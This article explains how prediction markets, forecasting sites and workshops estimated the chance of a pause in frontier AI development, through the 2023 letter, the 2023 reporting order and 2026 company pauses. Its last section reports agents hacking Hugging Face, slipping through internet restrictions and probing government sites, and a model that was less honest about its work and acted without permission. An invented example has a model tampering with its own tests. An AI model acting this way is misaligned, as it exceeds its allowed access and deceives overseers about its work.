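# Forecasts of a pause in frontier AI development: prediction markets, forecasting panels and scenario exercises

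## What counts as a pause, and how a probability of one is made

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work. Since early 2023, researchers, campaigners and some of the companies' own executives have argued over whether it should slow down or stop for a while, mostly because they fear that the models are becoming dangerous faster than anyone is learning to control them. Other people have tried to work out how likely a stop is by betting on it, answering questionnaires, entering forecasts on a website that keeps score, or writing scenarios and playing them out as games. Their answers are hard to compare, partly because "pause" has several meanings and partly because a market price, a median estimate and a scenario are different kinds of answer.

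### Three outcomes

In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was, according to *Pause For Thought*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Many of them had signed an open letter asking AI companies to halt for six months, but the organisers found nobody to argue for that. Some wanted the leading company to stop just before dangerous models arrived, for about as long as its lead over less careful rivals lasted. Others wanted a halt until a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration was operating, or a total stop that might last decades.

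Sorting pauses by who decides on them helps with forecasting. In a company pause, a developer voluntarily halts or delays training, research or release. A government-imposed restriction is a law or legally binding order that stops or limits the training or release of AI models. An international moratorium is an agreement between states, with enforcement, to halt AI development above some threshold. The threshold is often the amount of computation used in a training run, the process that produces a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The 2023 debaters thought that states would have to enforce such a ban by tracking high-performance chips and refusing to export them to countries that didn't join.

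One chief executive can order a company pause, whereas a moratorium needs rival governments to agree, so the two are unlikely to have similar probabilities. But a pause can still set a company back against its competitors. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, he calls the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

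Anthropic's delay in training a new AI model was a company pause by the definition above, since the developer delayed by its own choice. The Ukrainian news agency UNN used the word in its headline, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A bet on whether Anthropic would "announce a pause" could have resolved as Yes or No, depending on its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the outcome.

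An invented case shows how one event can settle three questions differently. Northfield, an imaginary American developer, halts its largest training run on 3 May because the model has tampered with its own tests. On 10 May the US government orders the company to keep the run stopped for ninety days, and China's foreign ministry welcomes the order. Suppose that forecasters had three questions open:

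- "Will the US government legally stop a training run this year?" ends as Yes.
- "Will the US and China agree this year to halt training above a FLOP threshold?" ends as No, because a friendly press statement binds nobody.
- "Will a leading developer choose to pause a training run for at least 30 days?" has no good answer. Northfield chose to stop, but after a week it no longer had a choice.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a rule for the Northfield question about choice. Its administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, and mark it Ambiguous when the facts are unclear. They also warn question writers that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No. This seems especially likely to affect questions about company pauses, because a developer can stop a training run for a month without telling anyone, whereas governments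 publish laws and most orders.

### Markets with real money

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if an event happens, and nothing if it does not. *Working with Event Contracts*, a guide from the US exchange Kalshi, explains why the price can be read as a probability. If an event has a 40% chance, a contract that pays one dollar is worth 40 cents on average. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher than the price expects to profit by buying, and the buying pushes the price up.

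Traders set the prices on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket by posting offers, and the offers not yet accepted make up the order book. A new question on Polymarket has no price until one trader's offer for Yes and another's offer for No add up to a dollar, such as 60 cents and 40 cents. The exchange then turns that dollar into one Yes contract and one No contract. After that, the site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask. If the highest bid for Yes is 34 cents and the lowest ask is 40, the site displays 37%, although a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller gets 34. If the gap is more than ten cents, the site instead displays the price of the last trade, which may be out of date on a question with little trading.

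How easily a trader can move a price depends on how many contracts others are bidding for or offering at that price. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, buyers bid 71 cents for 75,000 Yes contracts, while sellers ask 74 cents for only 5,010. About $3,700 would buy every Yes contract at 74 cents and force the next buyer to pay more. A bid of 71 cents for Yes is also an offer of No at 29 cents, so a trader would have to spend about $21,750 on No to use up the bids at 71. A question with few traders has fewer contracts on offer than this, and one person's order can shift the displayed probability by several points without any news.

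In a prediction market, traders profit from being right, as do market makers, who offer to both buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. Most of them did not come to trade on AI policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume in January 2026, and at 37% of Polymarket's. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders buy too much Yes in markets that mostly resolve No. Whether this holds for AI questions is unclear, but one would expect it when the question is whether something dramatic will happen by a set date.

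A bet on a distant event also ties up a trader's money for years. Suppose that a moratorium by the end of 2029 trades at 5 cents, and that a trader in late 2026 is certain it won't happen. She can buy No at 95 cents and collect a dollar three years later, a gain of about 1.7% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on her stake, a savings account is likely to do better, so she has little reason to make the trades that would push the price down from 5 cents to 1. A low price on a distant event may therefore overstate its probability.

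Somebody then has to decide what happened. At Kalshi, a staff member decides. At Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. Each voter therefore tries to guess how the others will vote, and the truth is normally the easiest guess. Astral Codex Ten describes a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, with over $100 million at stake. He appeared in a jacket that most news organisations at first declined to call a suit, though some later did. The voters changed sides several times before settling on No. Deciding whether a six-week delay counts as a pause raises much the same problem.

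### Play money on Manifold

Manifold lets any user write a question, and its users bet in mana, which Manifold does not exchange for cash. The site ran cash sweepstakes for a time but shut them down in early 2025 and, as it told its investors, went back to play money. Traders who are right gain mana and some standing among other traders.

A question that interests only a few users would often have no one to take the other side of a bet, so an automated market maker takes it. Manifold's *Maniswap* describes the market maker's formula, which adapts the method of the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap. According to Manifold's 2022 documentation, every trade must leave the weighted geometric mean of the numbers of Yes and No shares in the pool unchanged, with weights set by the question writer's starting probability. If that probability is 50%, the product of the two numbers stays constant, and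 the price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares.

If a Manifold pool holds 100 Yes and 100 No shares, their product is 10,000 and the displayed probability is 50%. Suppose a user bets 50 mana on Yes. The system converts the mana into 50 Yes and 50 No shares and adds them to the pool, which then holds 150 of each. It then gives the user Yes shares until the product is back to 10,000. The user gets 83.3 Yes shares at 0.60 mana each, and 66.7 remain in the pool. The displayed probability becomes 150/216.7, or 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same bet would have raised the probability from 50% to about 52%. A 19-point jump on a small Manifold question may therefore come from one person betting 50 units of play money, so it helps to check the size of the pool before interpreting the jump.

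### Forecasts without trading

Metaculus users enter their probabilities directly instead of betting. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* notes that anyone can sign up. The site combines the forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a simplified Metaculus example that ignores the weights, Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins with 20% and the median falls to 60%. Bailey then withdraws and it falls to 50%, although Alex and Cedar haven't changed their forecasts.

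Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than older ones. In its published formula, the nth standing forecast, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to e^√n. With a hundred standing forecasts, the newest twelve carry about half of the total weight. The community prediction can therefore react to news within days even if most users never return to the question, but it then mainly reflects the opinion of those who did.

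Metaculus users gain points, a public track record and, in tournaments, a share of a cash prize. The site's *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that gives forecasters the highest expected score when they enter the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes in an 80% chance can expect 28 points by entering 80%, 21 by entering 90%, and a loss of 34 by entering 99%. A question such as "Will a developer pause before 2030?" can end early only as Yes, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a high number at the start and a low one near the deadline. Metaculus removes this advantage by counting the time between an early ending and the planned closing date as zero points. The site accepts no forecast below 0.1%, even for a very unlikely treaty.

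Metaculus also collects conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else does or does not happen. For example, forecasters might estimate the probability of a US law on training runs if China restricts its own companies, and separately if it does not. The administrators annul the question whose assumption turns out false and do not score anyone on it.

A panel works differently because the organiser chooses who answers. The members may be AI researchers or superforecasters (people with a long record of accurate forecasts). Each member gives a probability, often with reasons, and sometimes gives another after reading what the others wrote. The organiser then reports the median. Using the median rather than the mean makes a large difference when an event is unlikely. If five members answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the median is 5% and the mean is 11.6%, and the member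 at 40% could move to 90% without changing the median. Panel members usually receive a fee, and some organisers add a prize for accuracy. For a question about 2040, any prize is many years away, so the motive to be accurate is mostly professional pride.

Scenarios usually don't produce a probability. An author works out who would do what and in which order, or a group does this in a tabletop exercise by playing governments and companies in a crisis. Some written scenarios include a branch in which the characters deliberately slow development. Working through the steps can reveal obstacles that a probability alone doesn't show, such as an official with no legal power to act. But a scenario is never settled as right or wrong the way a forecasting question is, and its authors gain readers and influence whether or not events follow the plot. Detail also misleads, because a story can seem likely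 at every step and still be unlikely overall. If five things must happen in turn, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of only 17%.

### Scores and deadlines

The simplest way to grade a forecast after its question has ended is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A 15% forecast scores 0.15² = 0.0225 if the event does not happen and (1 − 0.15)² = 0.7225 if it does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that ended in 2021.

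Readers can learn very little about a forecaster from a single score. Suppose one forecaster gave a company pause a 2% chance, another gave it 15%, and no pause occurred. They would score 0.0004 and 0.0225, which both look excellent, even though the second forecaster thought a pause more than seven times as likely. If a pause had occurred, they would have scored 0.9604 and 0.7225, which are both very poor. It takes many questions to distinguish such forecasters. With enough questions, one can check calibration, which is whether events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time.

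Deadlines are a separate problem, since a 30% chance within four years and a 10% chance within one are not directly comparable. A common remedy is to assume that the event has a constant rate r per year. The chance that it stays away for T years is then e^(−rT). If p is the probability that it happens within T years, then 1 − p = e^(−rT), and so r = −ln(1 − p)/T. Three invented forecasts of the same event:

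| Forecast | Yearly rate | Chance within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% within three months | 0.163 | 15.1% |
| 10% within one year | 0.105 | 10.0% |
| 30% within four years | 0.089 | 8.5% |

The forecast with the smallest number in the left-hand column is the boldest. The same arithmetic helps interpret changes in a forecast over time. If a question opens at 30% with four years to run and a year passes without the event, a forecaster who has learned nothing new should be at about 23.5%, so a fall of that size doesn't mean that a pause has become less likely.

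The assumption of a constant rate is crude and probably wrong for pauses. Halts tend to follow incidents, and laws follow legislative calendars, so the risk comes in bursts. The conversion is accurate enough to show that two forecasts differ by a factor of five, but not to tell whether 9% a year is really lower than 10%.

### What forecasters had to react to

- March 2023: An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months.
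- October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests to the government.
- January 2025: President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outdo people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.
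- June 2026: The US government issued an order against Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic.
- August and September 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own training and testing over safety concerns.
- September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along by then.

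## Forecasts made after the 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies would not agree. The letter also asked for the pause to be verifiable but didn't explain how to verify it.

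A developer can't be sure how powerful a model will be until it has trained it. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute suggested judging by the amount of computation used in training and pausing runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. It also believed that the companies would like a pause and might be continuing because of competitive pressure, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve.

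No company paused development, and no government imposed a moratorium. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. Its organiser Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom". Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued in its reply, *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, that companies may slow down if they wish but that a government ban would delay benefits in fields such as drug development and medical diagnosis.

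The market closest to the letter's six-month pause opened before the letter was published. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI or DeepMind make a public announcement*, 101 traders bet on whether either company would say, before the end of June 2023, that it intended to delay some of its research for safety reasons. One trader commented that public concern wouldn't be high enough "by next year". Others thought OpenAI had already met the terms because it held finished models back for months of safety checks, but the reply was that delaying a release is different from delaying research. The market resolved No in August. On 30 September, about a week after the requested six months would have ended, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus users whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting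 dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for all three.

### The AI Pathways workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute gathered about 20 people for two days to work out which policies might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and how likely governments were to adopt them. Some were Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting records, and the rest were specialists in AI or AI policy. Aldred (2023) published the results on 16 May in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. Most of the forecasts were low, even though the Institute was campaigning for a pause at the time.

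The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030 and asked the specialists which developments would push the world towards each. They ranked the answers and wrote questions about the twenty or so most important. In the scenario called "The Pause Perdures", society has chosen a limit on AI and enforces it, so no model is much better than GPT-4. The group working on it invented a plot in which terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in five countries. The scandal leads the US to promote a treaty against training runs above about 10^28 FLOP, and China complies to keep its access to chips. Aldred gives no probability for this plot. The nearest forecast is a 16% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring them to be open with each other about large training runs, a much weaker measure than a ban.

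Only five or six people answered each question, on average. With six answers, the median is halfway between the third and the fourth, so one person's change of mind can move it. Aldred himself warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". The four on US restrictions and reporting were:

| Policy | Deadline | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute capacity | by 2027 | 15% | None before 2026 |
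| Required reporting of large training runs | by 2026 | 15% | Ordered in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Enforced firmware updates that track the use of chips | by 2028 | 7% | Still open |
| Restrictions on access to models through an API | by 2027 | 7% | Open until the end of 2026 |

It is unclear which of two limits on "compute capacity" the 15% refers to, because Aldred uses both descriptions without printing the full question. The first is a limit on the total capacity that a person or company may own. The term had this meaning in Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, a public question with an earlier deadline, which resolved No. Manifold's copy of that question stood at 1.5% at one point. The second, of the kind the Institute had proposed, is a limit on the computation used in a single training run, which a company could obey while owning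 any number of chips.

### Why the participants expected so little

The participants put the chance of US compute restrictions by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened before then, and at 10% if not. They reasoned that such an event would win support for proposals that politicians did not yet take seriously. The definition of a moderate catastrophe was undemanding, since it covered any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%.

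These forecasts are not very consistent. If the chance of a moderate catastrophe by the start of 2025 was q, the overall chance of compute restrictions by then was 0.30q + 0.10(1 − q). Assuming catastrophes arrive at a constant rate, an 80% chance by 2030 implies that q was about 33%, which makes the chance of restrictions 16.5%. But the workshop gave compute restrictions only a 15% chance over a period that ended two years later. Different people may have answered the two questions, or the forecasters may have had different limits in mind. In either case, a difference of two or three percentage points between workshop forecasts is probably not meaningful.

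Participants also thought that compute restrictions might increase the number of labs at the frontier, because the leaders could no longer pull far ahead on compute. They gave a 68% chance of more than ten such labs in 2030 with restrictions and 51% without. Part of the effect comes from the definition, which counts a lab as at the frontier if its training run is within a factor of ten of the one that produces transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did). If the leader trains with 10^28 FLOP, a rival needs 10^27 to count, but if every lab were capped at 10^27, a rival would need only 10^26. More labs could mean more intense competition, but the group that discussed this expected the slower progress under a cap to matter more.

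Aldred calls this effect marginal, although 17 points is a large difference. Elsewhere in the report, the participants' median estimate is that four labs will be at the frontier of transformative AI, with an upper quartile of seven. Someone with those estimates should put the chance of more than ten labs below 25%. The two forecasts could refer to different years, since transformative AI may not arrive in 2030, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap between 25% and 51%.

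Participants worried that agents built on language models, such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which were new at the time, might improve their own software in a self-reinforcing cycle. Other programs send requests to a model through its API, or application programming interface. Participants put the chance of such a cycle at 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them. By that estimate, API restrictions were among the most useful policies they considered, but they thought the US had only a 7% chance of adopting them by 2027. Traders on Manifold were about as doubtful, giving chances of 4% to 9% to six API restrictions that the US might impose before 2026.

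Participants were more hopeful about the companies. They gave a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit before 2027 to constrain "capabilities development or deployment". The page for Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) shows a similar public question, with a deadline one year earlier, at 10%. The workshop's wording was easier to satisfy, since a joint promise to hold back one dangerous feature might count as constraining deployment. Even so, 50% looks high for people who gave Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about a 25% chance each of publicly opposing an AI race by 2025.

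### The reporting rule of October 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Manifold's *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2* reproduces the passage on reporting. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly powerful models that could threaten security, or showing an intent to develop them, would have to tell the government about:

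- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and how they protected these from theft
- the results of tests in which people try to make the model do harmful things.

Until the Secretary set other thresholds, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

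On an ordinary reading, the order met the condition in the 15% forecast less than six months after Aldred published it. Companies planning the largest training runs would have to report them, and the deadline for imposing this requirement was almost two years before the workshop's deadline. But "required reporting by 2026" could also mean that a requirement would exist when 2026 began, and by then Trump had revoked the order. The 15% forecast would score very badly on the first reading and very well on the second. The first seems more natural, since Aldred introduces the forecast as one about whether policies "will be implemented in the next few years".

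One 15% event coming true is weak evidence against the participants. If the four policies in the table were independent, the forecasts implied a 38% chance that at least one would happen. The timing is stronger evidence against them. Spread evenly over the period up to 2026, a 15% chance leaves only about 3% for the five and a half months between Aldred's report and the order. Participants had expected new rules to follow a catastrophe, but Biden signed the order before anything most people would call a catastrophe had happened. The political debate over regulation was already under way while they were forecasting. On the day Aldred's report appeared, Altman was in Washington asking the government to require licences for training large models.

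The order also came close to the measure described in another forecast question, Manifold's *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report*, which stood at 18% in an undated copy. The question was whether buyers of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train models, would have to report how they used them. According to its background text, this could happen through firmware, the software built into a chip, or at the level of a data centre. The order obliged owners to report that a large cluster existed, but not everything they did with it. The workshop's 7% was for an even more intrusive measure, government-enforced firmware updates that would track how chips were used.

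### Barnett's market on legal restrictions

Soon after the letter, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the AI forecasting organisation Epoch, opened a Manifold market titled *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, with a deadline of 1 January 2025. He expected more regulation than many traders did, and later estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause at some point. Eighty traders bet about 22,000 mana on the market, which resolved No on 6 January 2025.

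Little evidence survives of how the price moved. In April 2023, one trader put the chance at 15–20% in the comments. A list of related questions on the page for Manifold's *Will the US implement a policy for rapid shutdown* shows the market at 5%, but the list is undated, so it is unclear whether the order or the 2024 election moved the price. If the event was equally likely to happen at any time before the deadline, a chance of 17.5%, the middle of the trader's range, would have fallen to 5% by about July 2024 without any news, because less time remained.

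The same list gives a 19% chance that the US or China would enact "a moratorium of any kind" on training large language models by the end of 2024. A US moratorium would normally also count as a legal restriction, so most of the 19% would have to come from China or from moratoriums that failed Barnett's other conditions. More likely, one of the two prices was wrong and nobody could earn much by correcting it.

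The executive order quite clearly met the first two of Barnett's four conditions. An executive order signed by the president was an acceptable form of commitment under the criteria, and this one defined a large training run by a number of operations. The third condition required a start date but no end date, and the 90-day deadline arguably supplied the start date.

The order did not meet the fourth criterion, which required the government to restrict large training runs themselves. Barnett's two examples were making labs obtain permits before training and penalising those that trained without meeting "certain safety or governance requirements". The order let a company train a model of any size without permission, as long as it reported what it was doing. Someone who had bet on Yes could have argued that reporting was a governance requirement, and that the Defense Production Act has penalties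 for companies that fail to comply. But a company could avoid those penalties by filing its report, and could then continue the run. The criteria also use the word "moratorium" throughout, while the title mentions only "legal restrictions", so a trader who read just the title could easily have expected the order to count.

The licences Altman proposed would have been a much better fit for this subject, because a licence is a permit to train. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) opened the day after he asked for them, with a deadline of the end of 2025. It stood at 0.1%, the site's minimum, in one saved copy, and Manifold's version stood at 21% in another. Neither copy is dated, and much of the gap may come from how close the deadline was when each page was saved.

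### How the reporting rule ended

After Biden signed the order, some traders bet on whether it would survive in court. Manifold's *Will the AI compute/training reporting requirements in §4.2* put the chance of a legal challenge at 47%, but only three people had traded, for a total of 26 mana. The market that reproduces the order's text had seven traders and put the chance that courts would reject the cluster reporting requirements at 11%. Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, two weeks after Barnett's market on legal restrictions closed.

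The revocation also affected questions that depended on what the government knew about training runs. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) concerned models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold, and had a community prediction of 90%. Metaculus annulled the question, perhaps because the order no longer required companies to tell the government how much computation they had used.

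Other forecasters had asked directly what Trump's return would mean for the rule. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place* was a conditional question that would resolve Yes if, on 31 December 2025, all companies training or planning to train dual-use models above 10^26 operations had to give the government the same three kinds of information as under Biden's order. It stood at 12% in an undated copy. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025) shows the original at 5%, with 43 forecasters, next to a second version that included forecasts by automated programs (bots). The second version, which opened and closed on 1 November 2025, still stood at 15% more than nine months after the revocation. A new regulation with the same content would have counted, but the government had only two months left to write one.

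## Will an AI company pause? Questions on Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket

Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket each had questions on whether an AI company would pause, and the forecast probabilities ranged from 2.5% to 40%. Much of that range comes from differences in what counted as a pause and in how much had already happened when people made their forecasts.

### "All training runs above a certain size"

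Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) opened on 1 March 2024, with a deadline at the end of 2025. To resolve Yes, it required one of the three companies to announce that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size and to cite safety as the reason. A pause of any length counted. The criteria did not specify the size, so a company could in principle have met them by giving up only runs larger than any it was planning. A company that stopped its largest run without announcing it, or stopped one large run and continued another, would not have met them.

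Forecasters thought such an announcement very unlikely. When 81 people had answered on Metaculus, the median was 4% and the mean 6.7%. By the time 85 had answered, the median had fallen to 2.5%, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 1% and 5%. The passage of time alone could explain the fall, because at a constant yearly rate a 4% chance with a year to go becomes 2.5% with about seven months to go. The gap between the earlier median and mean suggests that a few people gave much higher forecasts than the rest. For example, if 76 of the 81 had said 4%, the other five would have needed to average about 48%.

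Manifold's users bet play money, called mana, on the same question. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training* had the same criteria as the original and was set to resolve the same way. One saved copy of the page shows 12% and another shows 4%. The 12% is probably the older price, because that copy lists 57 traders and 9,225 mana of bets, the 4% copy lists 59 traders and about 14,000 mana, and neither total normally goes down. The 12% copy also lists live prices for several events that had to happen by the end of 2024.

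If that order is right, Manifold's probability started well above Metaculus's and then fell to about the same level. Time passing probably explains only part of the fall, because if the chance of a pause were constant over time, about two-thirds of the remaining period would have to pass before 12% became 4%. More likely, a few people bet heavily on No. They had little reason to hurry, since a trader who trusted the Metaculus median could expect a gain of only about 9%, and not until 2026.

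None of the three companies is known to have announced such a pause by the deadline of 1 January 2026, so the answer would be No on both sites.

### Kalshi's wider contract

On 19 December 2024 Kalshi opened a real-money market on whether a major AI company would pause research for safety reasons before 2027. Under the contract terms, *AIPAUSE*, the market pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" or "any other AI research, for safety reasons". The terms set no minimum size or length for the pause, and pausing one model at one company is enough.

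The short version of the rules and the full terms differ on who can confirm a pause. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a page from a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the contract, lists only The New York Times as the source. The full terms also accept releases from the four companies. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* concludes from the short version that traders are effectively betting on whether the newspaper will publish a certain kind of article, but under the full terms a company blog post would be enough.

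One Kalshi user called the question "weird" in January 2026, because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. If routine delays count, Kalshi could have paid out at almost any time after the market opened. Yet the Solflare page shows a price of 13% in June 2026, so traders evidently thought Kalshi would require a bigger pause than its wording does. If they were 90% sure that one of the four companies would pause some piece of research before 2027, that price implies only a 14% chance that Kalshi would accept such a pause.

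The price may also have reflected very few traders' opinions. Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the market in late February 2026, when total trading since the opening had reached $27,258, or less than $2,000 a month. Kalshi's position accountability level, above which an exchange may question a member about a position, was $25,000, so one member could have held a position almost as large as all the trading in the market's first fourteen months. The scale of the price chart ran up to 40%, which suggests that the price had once been much higher.

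Kalshi bars employees of the four companies and of The New York Times from this market, along with anyone who holds material non-public information. The ban is reasonable, because an executive could otherwise buy Yes and then stop a training run. But it excludes the people best placed to predict a company pause and leaves the market to people who have to guess from public statements and earlier incidents.

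Even so, 13% was much higher than the Metaculus forecast. With a little under seven months left, it corresponds to about 22% a year, whereas 2.5% with half a year left would be about 5% a year. The difference is not surprising, because the Kalshi contract covers much more. A related market listed on both copies of the Manifold page put the chance that OpenAI alone would voluntarily pause its capabilities research before 2027 at 16%. At a constant rate, that chance would have fallen to about 5% by June 2026, which is consistent with 13% for four companies and any kind of research.

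### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed four pauses in their own work. The Metaculus question had already ended, but its wording can still serve as a test:

| Pause | Metaculus wording | Kalshi wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Arguable | Yes |
| Anthropic, August: higher-risk training environments | No | Yes |
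| OpenAI, September: training of its most capable models | Probably yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | Arguable | Probably yes |

OpenAI's August pause followed a break-in. During a test in July, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took its developers by surprise. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, its upcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes several measures:

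- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. This is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.
- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended.
- In its research clusters, it stopped running frontier models on tasks where they could execute code or reach the internet, and later allowed some of this again under tighter limits.
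- A significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

The August measures clearly fit the Kalshi wording, since OpenAI had paused training on several models and gave safety as the reason. The Metaculus wording is harder to apply because OpenAI chose what to stop by the type of training and the purpose of the model, and didn't mention a size. OpenAI did say it would do smaller-scale training while the largest run was on hold, which could be called a pause of everything above a certain size. But the hold applied to one planned run, and OpenAI did not say it had stopped pretraining, the earlier and usually longer stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

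The August pause is also hard to date. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian-language article based on The Guardian's reporting, notes that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it would end. Mia Glaese, the company's head of safety, told another outlet that things were still very far from normal. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, described the change as a slowdown in both developing and releasing models. The lack of clear dates did not matter on Kalshi, where any pause before 2027 would count, but it could have caused a long dispute on a market with a mid-August deadline.

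On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments. An environment is the simulated setting in which a model practises during reinforcement learning, such as a computer with a set of tools. Kalshi's wording covers this pause, as either training or "any other AI research", but the Metaculus wording does not, because Anthropic chose which environments to pause by risk, so a large run in a low-risk environment could continue.

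OpenAI paused again in September. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had stopped training its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links the pause to different misbehaviour, and the article counts it as the company's second in three months. Of the four pauses, this one is the closest to what Metaculus had described, because OpenAI announced it, gave a safety reason and applied it to all training of a class of models. A strict administrator could still have insisted on a size, since OpenAI defined the class by capability, but its most capable models are probably also among those that take the most computation to train.

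Days later OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Journal's report, as quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI treated the cancellation as separate from the training pause. It hoped to continue training from the same base model, and Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. Neither question wording clearly covers a cancelled release, since no training or research stopped.

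A cancelled release might have counted on a much looser market, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, which accepts a delayed product if the company cites safety as its main reason. The company must also have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI was still private in September and had no market capitalisation in the strict sense, so its pauses might not have met this requirement. The market stood at 25% in May 2026, but only three people had traded on it, for a total of 120 mana.

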